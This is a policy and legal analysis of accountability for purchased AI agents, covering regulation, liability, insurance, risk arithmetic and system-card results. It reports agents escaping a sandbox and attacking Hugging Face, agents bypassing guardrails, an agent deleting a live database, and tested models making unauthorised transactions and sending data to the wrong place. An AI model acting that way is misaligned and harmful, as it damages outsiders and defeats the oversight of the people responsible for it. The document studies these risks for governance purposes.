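The organisation can do much of the testing of a replacement model in advance, using old cases whose correct outcomes it knows and a sandbox where the agent cannot pay anyone. Checking 1,000 results at five minutes each takes about 83 hours. During an outage, this work would occupy all ten staff for a day while another 3,000 cases arrived, and they would have to repeat it if the test failed. Test results also go out of date. In mid-November, TecAdmin listed GPT-6.1 Sol among OpenAI's replacements for the GPT-5 family, but by 1 December the recommended replacement for GPT-5 itself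 was GPT-6.2 Sol.

Keeping all 60 staff would remove most of the saving from the agent, but retained staff are the only remedy that works when every model is unavailable or when the fault is in the agent vendor's own software. A company could keep enough people to handle its urgent cases and let the others wait.

Those people need practice, so once a quarter the company could switch the agent off for one type of case for half a day and have them do the work. It would learn whether they can handle 40 cases a day, whether their logins still work, and whether the written procedure matches what the agent does now. The exercise would delay some cases, but on a day the company chooses.

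### Who should have the final say

Truell's "neutral infrastructure" and OpenAI's "accountability" imply different answers to who should control an agent. Truell's phrase implies that the developer supplies the model, like electricity, and the customer decides what to do with it. OpenAI's implies that the developer has to answer for how people use its model, and so needs some power to refuse.

The customer organisation has a strong claim to decide on the agent's individual actions. It knows why it is disputing an invoice and which supplier it cannot do without. It also has to deal with the backlog if the agent stops. A developer that suspends a model to prevent one kind of harm may cause another, for instance by leaving thousands of people without an answer for two weeks.

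Developers also have commercial interests. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the withdrawal made access to models a means of competing. Anthropic is open to the same criticism. In June 2025 it restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, another coding tool, amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, according to AI Central. Two months later Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access after finding that OpenAI employees had used Claude for internal benchmarking.

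The argument for letting the developer stop an agent is that a single customer cannot see some dangers and may have no reason to prevent others. One company might treat a strange payment as an isolated mistake, while a developer that can monitor use may find the same behaviour at 200 companies. A customer may also accept a risk because most of the harm would fall on outsiders who never agreed to it. If the decision were always the customer's, nobody else in the supply chain could stop a profitable agent that endangered other people.

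Much of the disagreement disappears if the power to stop an agent is separate from the power to direct it. A developer can know that its model is unsafe without knowing whether a particular invoice is due. Either the developer or the customer could therefore stop the agent, but only the customer could tell it what to do. Developers already claim part of the power to stop agents through usage policies that limit what customers may delegate. The drawback is more interruptions, because an agent would run only while both sides allowed it.

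The harder disagreement is over who judges the developer's reasons. It makes sense to let a developer act immediately on a safety problem but require full notice in a commercial dispute, yet OpenAI's statement in August cited broken contracts as well as the risks of a more capable model. A contract could require the developer to state the safety problem, suspend only the affected functions where possible, and let an independent reviewer examine the decision afterwards. If some evidence is too sensitive to share with the customer, especially if it describes a weakness an attacker could use, the developer could give it to the reviewer instead.

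Even a justified stop can leave work half done. An agent might have cancelled an old order with a supplier without placing the new one, or told a passenger that a refund was coming without sending it. The customer therefore needs its own record of every unfinished task, stored where staff can read it when the agent and its vendor are both unavailable.

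## Who answers to regulators and injured outsiders

A British bank buys an agent that reads payment records and closes any account that criminals appear to be using. One Saturday the vendor updates the product, and the new version treats small, regular transfers abroad as a sign of money laundering. By Monday morning the agent has closed 400 accounts, 300 of which belong to people who were sending money to their families. Those customers can no longer receive wages in their accounts, and their rent payments fail.

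The bank may recover some of the cost under its contract with the vendor. But neither the 300 customers nor the bank's regulator signed that contract, so it cannot reduce what the bank owes them.

### What a bank still owes after outsourcing

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British banks treat their customers, sets out its outsourcing rules in SYSC 8, a chapter of its Handbook. A firm that outsources a critical or important function remains fully responsible for its regulatory obligations. Its senior staff cannot delegate their responsibility, and its obligations to customers stay the same. The FCA would therefore treat the bank as having closed the 300 accounts.

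The rules also shape the contract. Reed and colleagues note that a firm must ensure its supplier discloses any development that could materially affect its work, cooperates with the regulator, and gives the firm, its auditors and the regulator access to data and premises. Outsourcing suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial firms. A bank may therefore get audit rights that the manufacturer with the invoice agent would have to negotiate. But the disclosure rule helps only if the vendor realises that a change matters, and this vendor may have thought Saturday's update was routine.

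These rules suit an agent that the vendor runs for the bank. If the bank builds its own agent on a licensed model, the arrangement looks more like buying software, and the outsourcing rules may not cover the model developer. The bank still has to achieve the outcomes that the FCA's general principles require, such as fair treatment of customers.

Individual managers can also be held responsible. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager answers for a defined part of the business. If the firm breaks a rule in that part, the FCA can penalise a manager who did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that job. In this case, the FCA might ask whether the manager knew that the vendor could update the agent without notice, and whether she had capped the number of accounts the agent could close. A cap of 20 a day would have limited the weekend's closures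 to 40. Having no cap would be harder to defend than failing to predict this particular mistake.

In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly supervised the supplier moving it to a new IT system. The move went wrong in 2018 and left customers unable to use their accounts. The case did not involve AI, but a manager who buys an agent faces the same kind of duty.

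The FCA's Mills Review (2026) on the long-term effects of AI on retail financial services identified a gap in this system. Reed and colleagues quote its warning that a regulator may be unable to identify "a de facto responsible party", and that responsible individuals may be unable to exercise "meaningful human control". The bank will always have a named manager responsible for closures. But if she took every reasonable step and the agent still closed the accounts, the FCA could act against the bank but not against her. If she had formal authority over closures but no practical way to stop them, penalising her would do little to prevent the next mistake.

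### Should regulators reach the suppliers?

Reed and colleagues think supervision after the event will fail for autonomous AI. Regulators now rely largely on a firm's own account of what went wrong. That works reasonably well when employees can explain their decisions and a mistake points to a bad procedure. An AI agent may give a false explanation and may act differently the next time it meets the same facts, so one breach reveals little about later ones.

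Firms also have a reason not to monitor their agents closely. When a bank monitors its agent thoroughly, it collects evidence that regulators can use against it, and it can less plausibly say it did not know about a problem. If it discovers bias, for example, it may have documented breaches of financial rules, data protection law and the EU's AI Act at once.

The bank may also be unable to fix the problems it finds. Only the vendor knows what changed on Saturday, and perhaps only the model developer knows why the model responded as it did. Reed and colleagues conclude that regulating only the firm that uses the AI makes that firm liable for risks it cannot understand or control.

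They want supervisors to have access to logs and test results while a system is running, and possibly the power to suspend it. People could not read those logs fast enough, so AI systems would do most of the supervision, as the Mills Review also recommends. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also told US senators that agents' speed and volume often make detailed human supervision impossible, and that companies already use AI systems to monitor others (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

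A regulator that can see complaints across many firms can detect a shared problem more easily than any one firm can. Suppose ten banks use the same agent, each normally gets 20 complaints a week about closed accounts, and a bad update raises that to 30. If complaints arrive independently, a bank's weekly total typically varies by about 4.5 (the square root of 20), so ten extra complaints could be chance. Across all ten banks, complaints rise from 200 to 300, while the normal variation is only about 14, so a supervisor with the combined figures would know almost immediately that something had changed.

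Reed and colleagues suggest that regulators can reach suppliers indirectly, by requiring firms to obtain certain contract terms, as SYSC 8 does, or can regulate suppliers directly. Since 2025 Britain has had a Critical Third Parties regime, under which the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A designated supplier has to assess itself every year, test how it would cope with disruption and take part in incident exercises. Reed and colleagues expect the large model developers to become candidates for designation as banks come to depend on them.

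That regime would suit an outage at a developer that serves every major bank. It would help the 300 customers much less, because a vendor can wrongly close a few hundred accounts without threatening the financial system. Many agent vendors will also be too small to designate. Foreign governments may object to Britain regulating their companies, and a supplier with customers in 30 countries could face 30 sets of rules.

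There is a good case that the existing responsibility is enough. The bank chose the agent, saves money by using it and can refuse to buy from a vendor that will not explain its updates. Customers also need one organisation to complain to, and they would be worse off if the bank could send them to a software company they had never heard of. Regulators have so far been unsympathetic to organisations that blame their software. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority rejected this.

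Some failures are also easier to learn from than Reed and colleagues suggest. The bank's agent made the same kind of mistake 300 times, and the bank could run old records through both versions of the product and compare the results. Reviewing actions afterwards works least well when they are rare and erratic, but a bad update or a badly chosen permission produces a pattern of errors.

The existing rules therefore work better for compensation than for prevention, because they let customers hold the bank responsible but cannot give the bank information that only its suppliers have. Reed and colleagues would keep the bank primarily responsible and add duties for companies further up the supply chain, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. Microsoft, which sells AI services to banks, funded their research, although the proposals would increase regulation of companies like Microsoft.

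They also propose, less convincingly, that where no better measure exists, an AI system should perform at least as well as a human would. Suppose staff used to review 1,000 accounts a month and wrongly close 20, while the agent reviews 10,000 and wrongly closes 100. The agent meets the standard because its error rate is half that of the staff, but it harms five times as many people. If most of the 100 send money abroad, it may also be discriminating against people who do. A regulator would need to limit the total harm and how unevenly it falls, as well as the error rate.

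### Providers and deployers in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. The provider, usually the agent vendor, must manage the system's risks, document how it works, design it so that people can oversee it, and assess whether it complies with the Act before selling it. Once official EU standards exist, a system that follows them will be presumed to comply.

Reed and colleagues summarise five main duties that Article 26 places on the deployer, meaning the customer organisation. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, ensure the quality of its input data, monitor the system and keep its logs, and suspend it if a risk emerges. Most of these are duties to take care. For example, the deployer must give its overseers suitable training, but it does not guarantee that they will catch every error. Reed and colleagues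 read the duty to suspend as absolute.

The Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its purpose, not by whether it acts without review. Its list includes software that filters job applications or assesses a person's creditworthiness, so a tool that only ranks applicants is likely to be high-risk. The invoice agent is not on the list, even though it can send money without review. The bank's agent may also fall outside the list, because closing accounts is not a listed use and the entry on creditworthiness exempts fraud detection.

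A customer can also become the provider. If an employer buys a general-purpose agent to answer emails and then uses it to rank job applicants, the employer has given the system a high-risk purpose and takes on the provider's duties. The employer could make this change just by writing a new prompt, without buying anything or consulting a lawyer.

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. A European employer buying a ranking tool before the duties begin should still ask for the documents the provider will eventually have to produce, because the tool may be in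 use for years.

### When a defective agent counts as a product

The AI Act mostly sets out what companies must do to avoid harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, deals with compensation. It applies through each member state's implementing laws to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a person's own device or on a vendor's servers. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely.

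Manufacturers also remain liable for defects introduced after the sale by updates under their control. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so a claimant might sue both the agent vendor and the model developer. Neither can use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person, so a vendor's usual cap of 12 months' fees would not apply to that claim.

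The directive covers far fewer kinds of harm than agents can cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for business and data used for professional purposes. A patient injured by a defective medical agent could have a strong claim. PocketOS, which lost its bookings, would have no claim because it is a company. The bank's customers would also struggle, because a missed rent payment is a purely financial loss, and they would have to rely on the bank's duties or on other national law.

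### Hacking without a hacker

The US debate has focused on agents that break into other organisations' systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. More than 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 carried out the attack, according to a METR investigation that Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) summarises.

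*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains why prosecutors would have difficulty bringing charges over the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), requires them to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack. Leonard Bailey, who used to run a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current law. Yet Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the published reports would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

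Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks the defence gets weaker with each incident. The first company whose agents hacked a system could say it had not known they were capable of it, but after several such incidents a company can no longer claim surprise. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the company knew its agents were hacking a particular system, not just that agents sometimes hack.

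Civil claims may be easier. Dickinson Wright notes that the CFAA lets a victim with at least $5,000 in losses sue, but that claim has the same difficulty over intent. A negligence claim requires only that the company owed the victim a duty of care and caused the injury by failing to take reasonable precautions. Some courts are also willing to treat AI as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims over an AI chatbot proceed.

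### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) announced a bill to close the gap in hacking law. The table is based on the summary in MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

| | Operator of an agent | Developer of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Running an agent that causes hacking damage or loss | Failing to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking |
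| State of mind | Knowingly runs the agent, which "recklessly" causes the harm | Knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack |
| Consequence | Provisions of the CFAA apply | Criminal and civil liability |

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence.

The word "recklessly" could be hard to apply to an agent. In law, a reckless person knows of a serious risk and takes it anyway, and an agent has no state of mind that a court could examine in this way. Hawley described the idea more conventionally in a newspaper article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, writing that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". On that reading, the court would examine the company's decision to deploy the agent.

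Suppose the manufacturer's invoice agent cannot find a payment date, so it guesses the password to a supplier's website and copies the supplier's records. The manufacturer knowingly ran the agent. If the vendor had warned that the agent sometimes guessed passwords and the manufacturer switched it on without restrictions, a prosecutor could argue that the manufacturer was reckless. Without a warning, the case would be much weaker.

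After the summer of 2026, by contrast, a developer of leading models could hardly claim it had no reason to know that they can hack, so its defence would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. "Had reason to know" is also a lower standard than the one Hawley outlined in a newspaper article two days before the announcement, when he proposed charging companies that know their agents are capable of crimes. An agent vendor could count as the developer, the operator or both, because it may build the product and also run it for the customer.

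The bill is about hacking, so it would not help the bank's customers, a passenger who was denied a refund, or a business whose supplier's agent broke a promise.

The bill had not become law by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright was still describing what would happen "if it passes". *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the senators had formally introduced it, but Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, says only that they "announced" it. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

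Hawley's position conflicts with that of much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation and prefers voluntary commitments. At the hearing on 30 September, other Republican senators stressed competition with China. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), an opinion piece, also stresses this competition and argues that heavy penalties would discourage development. It compares the bill to making a carmaker pay when robbers escape in its car.

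That comparison works when a criminal directs an agent to break into a bank, but not for the Hugging Face attack, where the software chose the target on its own. A closer comparison would be a car that drove itself to the bank because of how its manufacturer had trained it.

The objection to criminal penalties is stronger. *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* (Keith, 2026) reports that speakers at a Congressional Internet Caucus panel warned against automatically assigning criminal intent to a developer whose agent broke the law. A civil claim compensates the victim, but a criminal conviction can send someone to prison, which is usually reserved for people who at least knew of the danger. Congress could meet much of this objection by keeping the "had reason to know" standard for civil cases and requiring actual knowledge for criminal ones.

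Bailey told Johnson he was unsure that amending the CFAA to cover these attacks would help, because hacking laws are meant to be neutral about technology.

### Two suits against OpenAI

Two plaintiffs are suing under existing law while Congress considers new legislation. Dickinson Wright describes both suits, and the claims below are the plaintiffs' allegations, not court findings.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime statute and its unfair competition law. It argues that OpenAI cannot avoid the consequences of unsafe actions by claiming that an AI did it. OpenAI is contesting the suit, and points to the technical report it published and its decisions to slow development and hold back a model for not meeting its safety standards. Those steps may show that OpenAI acted responsibly after the attack, but they are weaker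 evidence of its precautions beforehand. The non-profit may also face an obstacle, because private plaintiffs under both laws generally have to show that they suffered a loss themselves.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, from advertising ChatGPT as safe or reliable, and from offering it to minors in the state. The complaint alleges that by late September AI developers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their products had bypassed guardrails, escaped sandboxes or done something similar. That figure could include both serious intrusions and blocked attempts to open a file, so its significance depends on what the developers counted.

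Neither suit is a good test of who answers for a purchased agent. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI trained the model, ran the agents and controlled the environment, so the plaintiffs do not have to separate its responsibility from a customer's. When a customer supplies the goal and the login, the vendor and the customer can each blame the other. Buyers may learn more about that problem from *Mobley v. Workday*, although it concerns hiring decisions.

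### What insurance covers

Insurance may not cover losses that a company cannot recover from its vendor. In January 2026 ISO, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One form, CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) arising out of generative AI. A narrower form, CG 40 48, removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.

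General liability insurance was never likely to cover most of the losses described here, because an overpaid invoice or a wrongly closed account injures nobody and damages no physical property. Claims over bad professional work usually fall under errors and omissions insurance, and claims against executives under directors' and officers' insurance. The US insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for both kinds of policy, which applies to any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. An insurer could use this wording to refuse a claim because the company used AI somewhere in the process, even if a person made the mistake.

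Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, began offering a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays for certain losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The policy suits an agent whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, but it might not pay out if an agent's accuracy stays at 95% and one of its mistakes is disastrous.

A customer organisation should therefore ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers specific events, such as the agent paying the wrong supplier, deleting a customer's data, or entering a system without permission. It should also ask whether the answer changes if no person approved the action. The exclusions are optional, so two companies with the same kind of policy may get different answers.

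Insurance also matters to outsiders, because a judgment against a small, uninsured vendor may be worth nothing. Keith reports that the Caucus panel discussed mandatory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear accidents. Under that law, reactor operators buy private insurance and must all contribute if the damages from an accident exceed that cover. A similar scheme might pay for an AI catastrophe. For ordinary mistakes, requiring anyone who sells agents to carry a minimum level of insurance would probably do more good.

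### Outsiders who do not know an agent acted

All these remedies depend on the injured person knowing whom to blame. Jake Moffatt knew he had used Air Canada's chatbot and could show the tribunal its answers. But a bank customer may not know whether an employee, an AI agent or a fixed rule closed her account.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that a company can have a complete technical record of an agent's action while the person affected has no notice of it, no reference number and no way to get it corrected. They examined 63 public sources on agents (46 research papers and 17 other items, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks) and recorded which controls a reader could clearly see in each.

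| Control | Sources in which it was clearly visible, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Software between the model and the tools it uses | 40 |
| Records of what the agent did | 37 |
| Where the agent stops for a check | 6 |
| Independence of whatever checks the result | 4 |
| A way to reverse or repair an action | 2 |
| A way for someone to challenge an action | 1 |

The contrast is large, but it measures what authors chose to publish. Most of the sources are research papers, and a paper about how an agent edits code is unlikely to describe a complaints procedure. Shi and DiFranzo also chose sources with plenty of technical detail, so the sample does not represent agent products in general. They do not claim that the missing controls are absent in practice, though an outsider can use only the controls she can find.

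Two proposals in Congress would make agents easier to identify. A draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) would require agents to show other companies' websites that they have valid authorisation. Warner introduced the bill, S. 5051, in July, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. In the House, Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler want a federal standards body to write rules that help companies identify the agents on their networks and who is behind them. The rules would be voluntary for most organisations, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Both proposals would help a company whose website an agent visits more than they would help someone who receives a letter or finds that a payment has not arrived.

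Under data protection law in Britain and the EU, a company that makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means generally has to tell them, and they can contest the decision and ask for a person to review it. The bank's customers could use these rights, and could also complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. But the law may bar a bank that suspects money laundering from telling a customer why it closed her account. Competent human review is more important in such cases, because the customer cannot correct a mistake she hasn't been told about.

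Businesses have fewer protections, since data protection rights belong to individuals. If the manufacturer's agent wrongly cuts a supplier's invoice from £900 to £840, the supplier may simply receive £60 less. It might blame its own records or decide that £60 is not worth disputing. The manufacturer would never learn of the mistake, and the agent could repeat it with other suppliers.

Shi and DiFranzo suggest that affected people may need to know only what the agent did to them, what authority it claimed, which organisation is responsible and how to get a correction. A short email could tell the supplier that an automated agent acting for the manufacturer reduced invoice 1042 by £60 because the tax rate did not match the order, and that the accounts office will check the change if the supplier replies within 30 days. The email should carry the same reference number as the agent's log so that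 the clerk who receives the reply can find the original invoice and reverse the change.

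## How the risks of advising and acting compare

The cases so far include software that only estimates or ranks, agents that bargain with suppliers, and an agent that deleted a database. The table compares what each could do, who could prevent a mistake and who bore the consequences. The rows for nH Predict and Workday assume the plaintiffs' claims are true, but nobody has proved them.

| Case | Action allowed | Check before effect | Can anyone undo it? | People or firms exposed | Who could have stopped the harm | Who bore the loss |
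|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | Estimate days of care | Insurers' staff, allegedly under pressure to agree | The refusal to pay, but not the missed care | Possibly thousands of patients | naviHealth and the insurers | Patients and their families |
| Workday | Score and rank applicants | Recruiters, who may not read low-ranked applications | Rarely, once the employer has hired someone else | Possibly millions of applicants | Workday and the employers | Rejected applicants |
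| Air Canada's chatbot | Answer questions | None | Yes, with money | Anyone who asked about the fare | Air Canada | Air Canada, after the passenger brought a claim |
| Klarna's assistant | Answer customers, manage refunds and returns | Not public | Usually, for a refund | Customers in two-thirds of service chats | Klarna | Customers with complicated problems |
| Walmart's negotiator | Agree terms with suppliers | Limits that buyers and lawyers set in advance | Only by ending or renegotiating the contract | 89 suppliers in the pilot, more later | Walmart | No reported loss |
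| PocketOS's coding agent | Run commands, including on live systems | None that worked | Not by PocketOS, though Railway recovered the data | PocketOS and its rental customers | PocketOS, Railway, Cursor and Anthropic | PocketOS and the rental businesses |
| Salesloft Drift | Use stored tokens to reach customers' records | None for a request with a valid token | No, once someone has copied the data | Over 700 organisations | Salesloft, and customers that could have narrowed the access | Customers, and the people in their records |
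| Cursor and OpenAI | Write and run code using OpenAI's models | 76 days' notice of the cut-off | Yes, and OpenAI did | Users behind about 5% of Cursor's traffic | OpenAI and SpaceX | Customers that had already rebuilt their agents |

An advisory tool can affect as many people as an agent. nH Predict and Workday's software may have affected more people than PocketOS's agent did, because large organisations used them on so many cases. When a tool acts, the main difference is that people have less time to catch a mistake. A care coordinator has days to question an estimate from nH Predict, while PocketOS had seconds to catch its agent's mistake.

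In most of these cases, part of the loss fell on people who could not have prevented it. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore underestimate the risk, whether the AI advises or acts.

These cases became public because someone sued or published an account, so they don't show how often advisory tools or agents fail. A company choosing between an advisory tool and an agent for a particular task needs its own estimate of how often each would fail.

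### Expected loss

The expected loss is the average loss a company would see if it repeated the same work many times:

N × e × (1 − c) × s

N is the number of cases, e is the error rate, c is the share of errors caught before they take effect, and s is the average loss per uncaught error. Suppose a company handles 10,000 cases a month, the software gets 2% of them (200) wrong, and an uncaught error costs $50.

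| Review | Uncaught errors | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch 80% | 40 | $2,000 |
| Reviewers catch 20% | 160 | $8,000 |
| No review | 200 | $10,000 |

An advisory tool with inattentive reviewers is therefore much closer to an unreviewed agent than to a well-reviewed tool. If each case takes one minute to review and a reviewer costs $30 an hour, reviewing all 10,000 also costs $5,000. Good reviewers prevent losses of $8,000, but poor ones prevent only $2,000, so the company would lose less by accepting the errors than by paying poor reviewers.

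Switching to an agent can change the risk in two ways besides removing the reviewer. Agents make each case cheaper, so the company may handle more of them, which raises N in the formula. The company may also automate only its simplest cases, which lowers e and probably s.

The result depends heavily on whose losses s includes. An insurer that wrongly ends a patient's care saves money unless the patient successfully challenges the decision. If the insurer counted only its own costs, it could set s to zero or less, and no amount of review would look worthwhile.

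### Limiting the worst action

Suppose the agent also takes a disastrous action once in 100,000 cases, and each one costs $2 million. In a month of 10,000 cases, the company should expect 0.1 of these actions, which adds $200,000 to the expected loss. That is 20 times the cost of all the ordinary errors without review.

In most months, the company's records would not show this. The company would have about a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster in any one month, and its records would then show a loss of about $10,000. A manager who looked at those records might spend money to halve the ordinary error rate, which would save $5,000, although making the disaster 2.5% less likely would save the same amount on average.

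The next table compares several controls.

| Arrangement | Ordinary errors | Rare action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review and no limits | $10,000 | $200,000 | $210,000 |
| Half as many ordinary errors | $5,000 | $200,000 | $205,000 |
| Reviewers catch 80% of everything | $2,000 | $40,000 | $42,000 |
| No review, payments capped at $5,000 | $10,000 | $500 | $10,500 |
| No review, deletions reversible for 48 hours | $10,000 | $10,190 | $20,190 |

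The cap helps if the rare action is a payment. It reduces the most that one mistake can cost from $2 million to $5,000, which makes the expected loss $500 (0.1 × $5,000). The company also needs a daily limit, because 400 payments of $5,000 would add up to $2 million. Genuine bills above $5,000 go to a person for approval. If there are 100 of these a month and each takes five minutes, the approvals take about eight hours a month.

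Reversible deletion gives staff a second chance to catch an error after the agent has acted. The figure in the table assumes they notice 95% of bad deletions in time and spend $2,000 on each recovery, while the other 5% still cost $2 million.

In this example, the capped agent with no reviewer has a lower expected loss than an uncapped system with good reviewers. The calculation assumes the cap always works, so the cap has to be an enforced permission. The average also understates the risk to a small company, because it spreads a $2 million loss over ten months at $200,000 a month. The real loss would arrive all at once and could put the company out of business.

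### How errors build up and spread

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing a 20-step task with every step right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. For a 100-step task it is about 37%. A clerk using an advisory tool might check each result before starting the next step, while an agent builds each step on the one before.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one. If the agent notices and repairs half of its mistakes, it effectively gets each step right 99.5% of the time, and the chance of finishing 20 steps correctly rises to about 90%. An early error can also make later ones more likely. For example, an agent that opens the wrong customer's account will probably carry out the remaining steps on that account, even if it performs each of them correctly.

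Errors can also affect many companies at once. Suppose each of 100 companies has a 1% chance of trouble in any month. If the causes are unrelated, about one company has trouble each month. If all 100 use the same agent and its updates are the only cause, they might have no trouble for 99 months and then all have trouble in the same month. The average number of failures is the same, but the vendor has to help 100 customers at once and may be unable to compensate them all. An outage can also affect every customer at once, but everyone can see it.

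A bad update to an advisory tool also reaches every customer, but people at each company review the tool's advice. If the reviewers at each company have a 10% chance of noticing and reporting the fault on any given day, at least one of the 100 companies will almost certainly report it on the first day. With agents, if only ten companies still check a sample of the work, the chance of a report on the first day is 65%. A company that checks its own agent therefore also protects the vendor's other customers.

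A vendor with 100 customers can limit the damage from a faulty update by releasing it to five of them a week before the rest. A second AI system that checks the agent's work helps less if both run on the same model, because both may misread an invoice in the same way.

### Reliability over repeated tasks

Developers usually publish how often a model succeeds on one attempt, but a company that gives an agent the same kind of work every day also needs to know how consistent it is. AA-AnalystAgent, a benchmark by the firm Artificial Analysis, tests whether a model can find and combine figures from real documents, for example to work out how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five independent attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches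 GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

That result could describe two different systems. If every question were equally hard, a model that answered correctly 91% of the time would get all five attempts right on about 62.5% of questions, because 0.91⁵ is about 0.62. Alternatively, the model might always answer 62.5% of the questions correctly and always fail the rest. A company could find consistent failures by testing and keep those tasks for people. Random failures are harder to manage because a task that went well in testing can still fail in use.

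The benchmark tests answers, so it doesn't measure what happens when an agent acts on a wrong one. Scores for longer tasks can also hide important failures. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, using a measure that gives partial credit. An agent that finds the right booking and calculates the right refund but pays it to the wrong card might do well on such a measure. The main measure in Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark, is stricter and gives zero to any work with a material factual error.

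Agents also still fail many ordinary computer tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%, taking roughly 75 minutes. These are the developer's own results, and they measure whether the model can do the work, not whether it stays within its authority.

### Staying within authority

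OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model in September, contains the most detailed public figures on this question. OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace software for email, messaging, project management and sales. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions that made unauthorised actions easy, but each task could be completed safely.

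OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of written instructions for when the model should stop and get the user's approval. The policy is on by default for users. The table shows how often the models did something they should not have done.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
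| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent to the wrong place | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The newer model did much better than the older one, and the written policy helped the older one a lot. Even with the newer model and the written policy, the agent still made an unauthorised transaction about once in 23 attempts. OpenAI designed the tasks to be difficult, so this rate is not a good estimate for ordinary work. The results do suggest that instructions reduce overreach without eliminating it.

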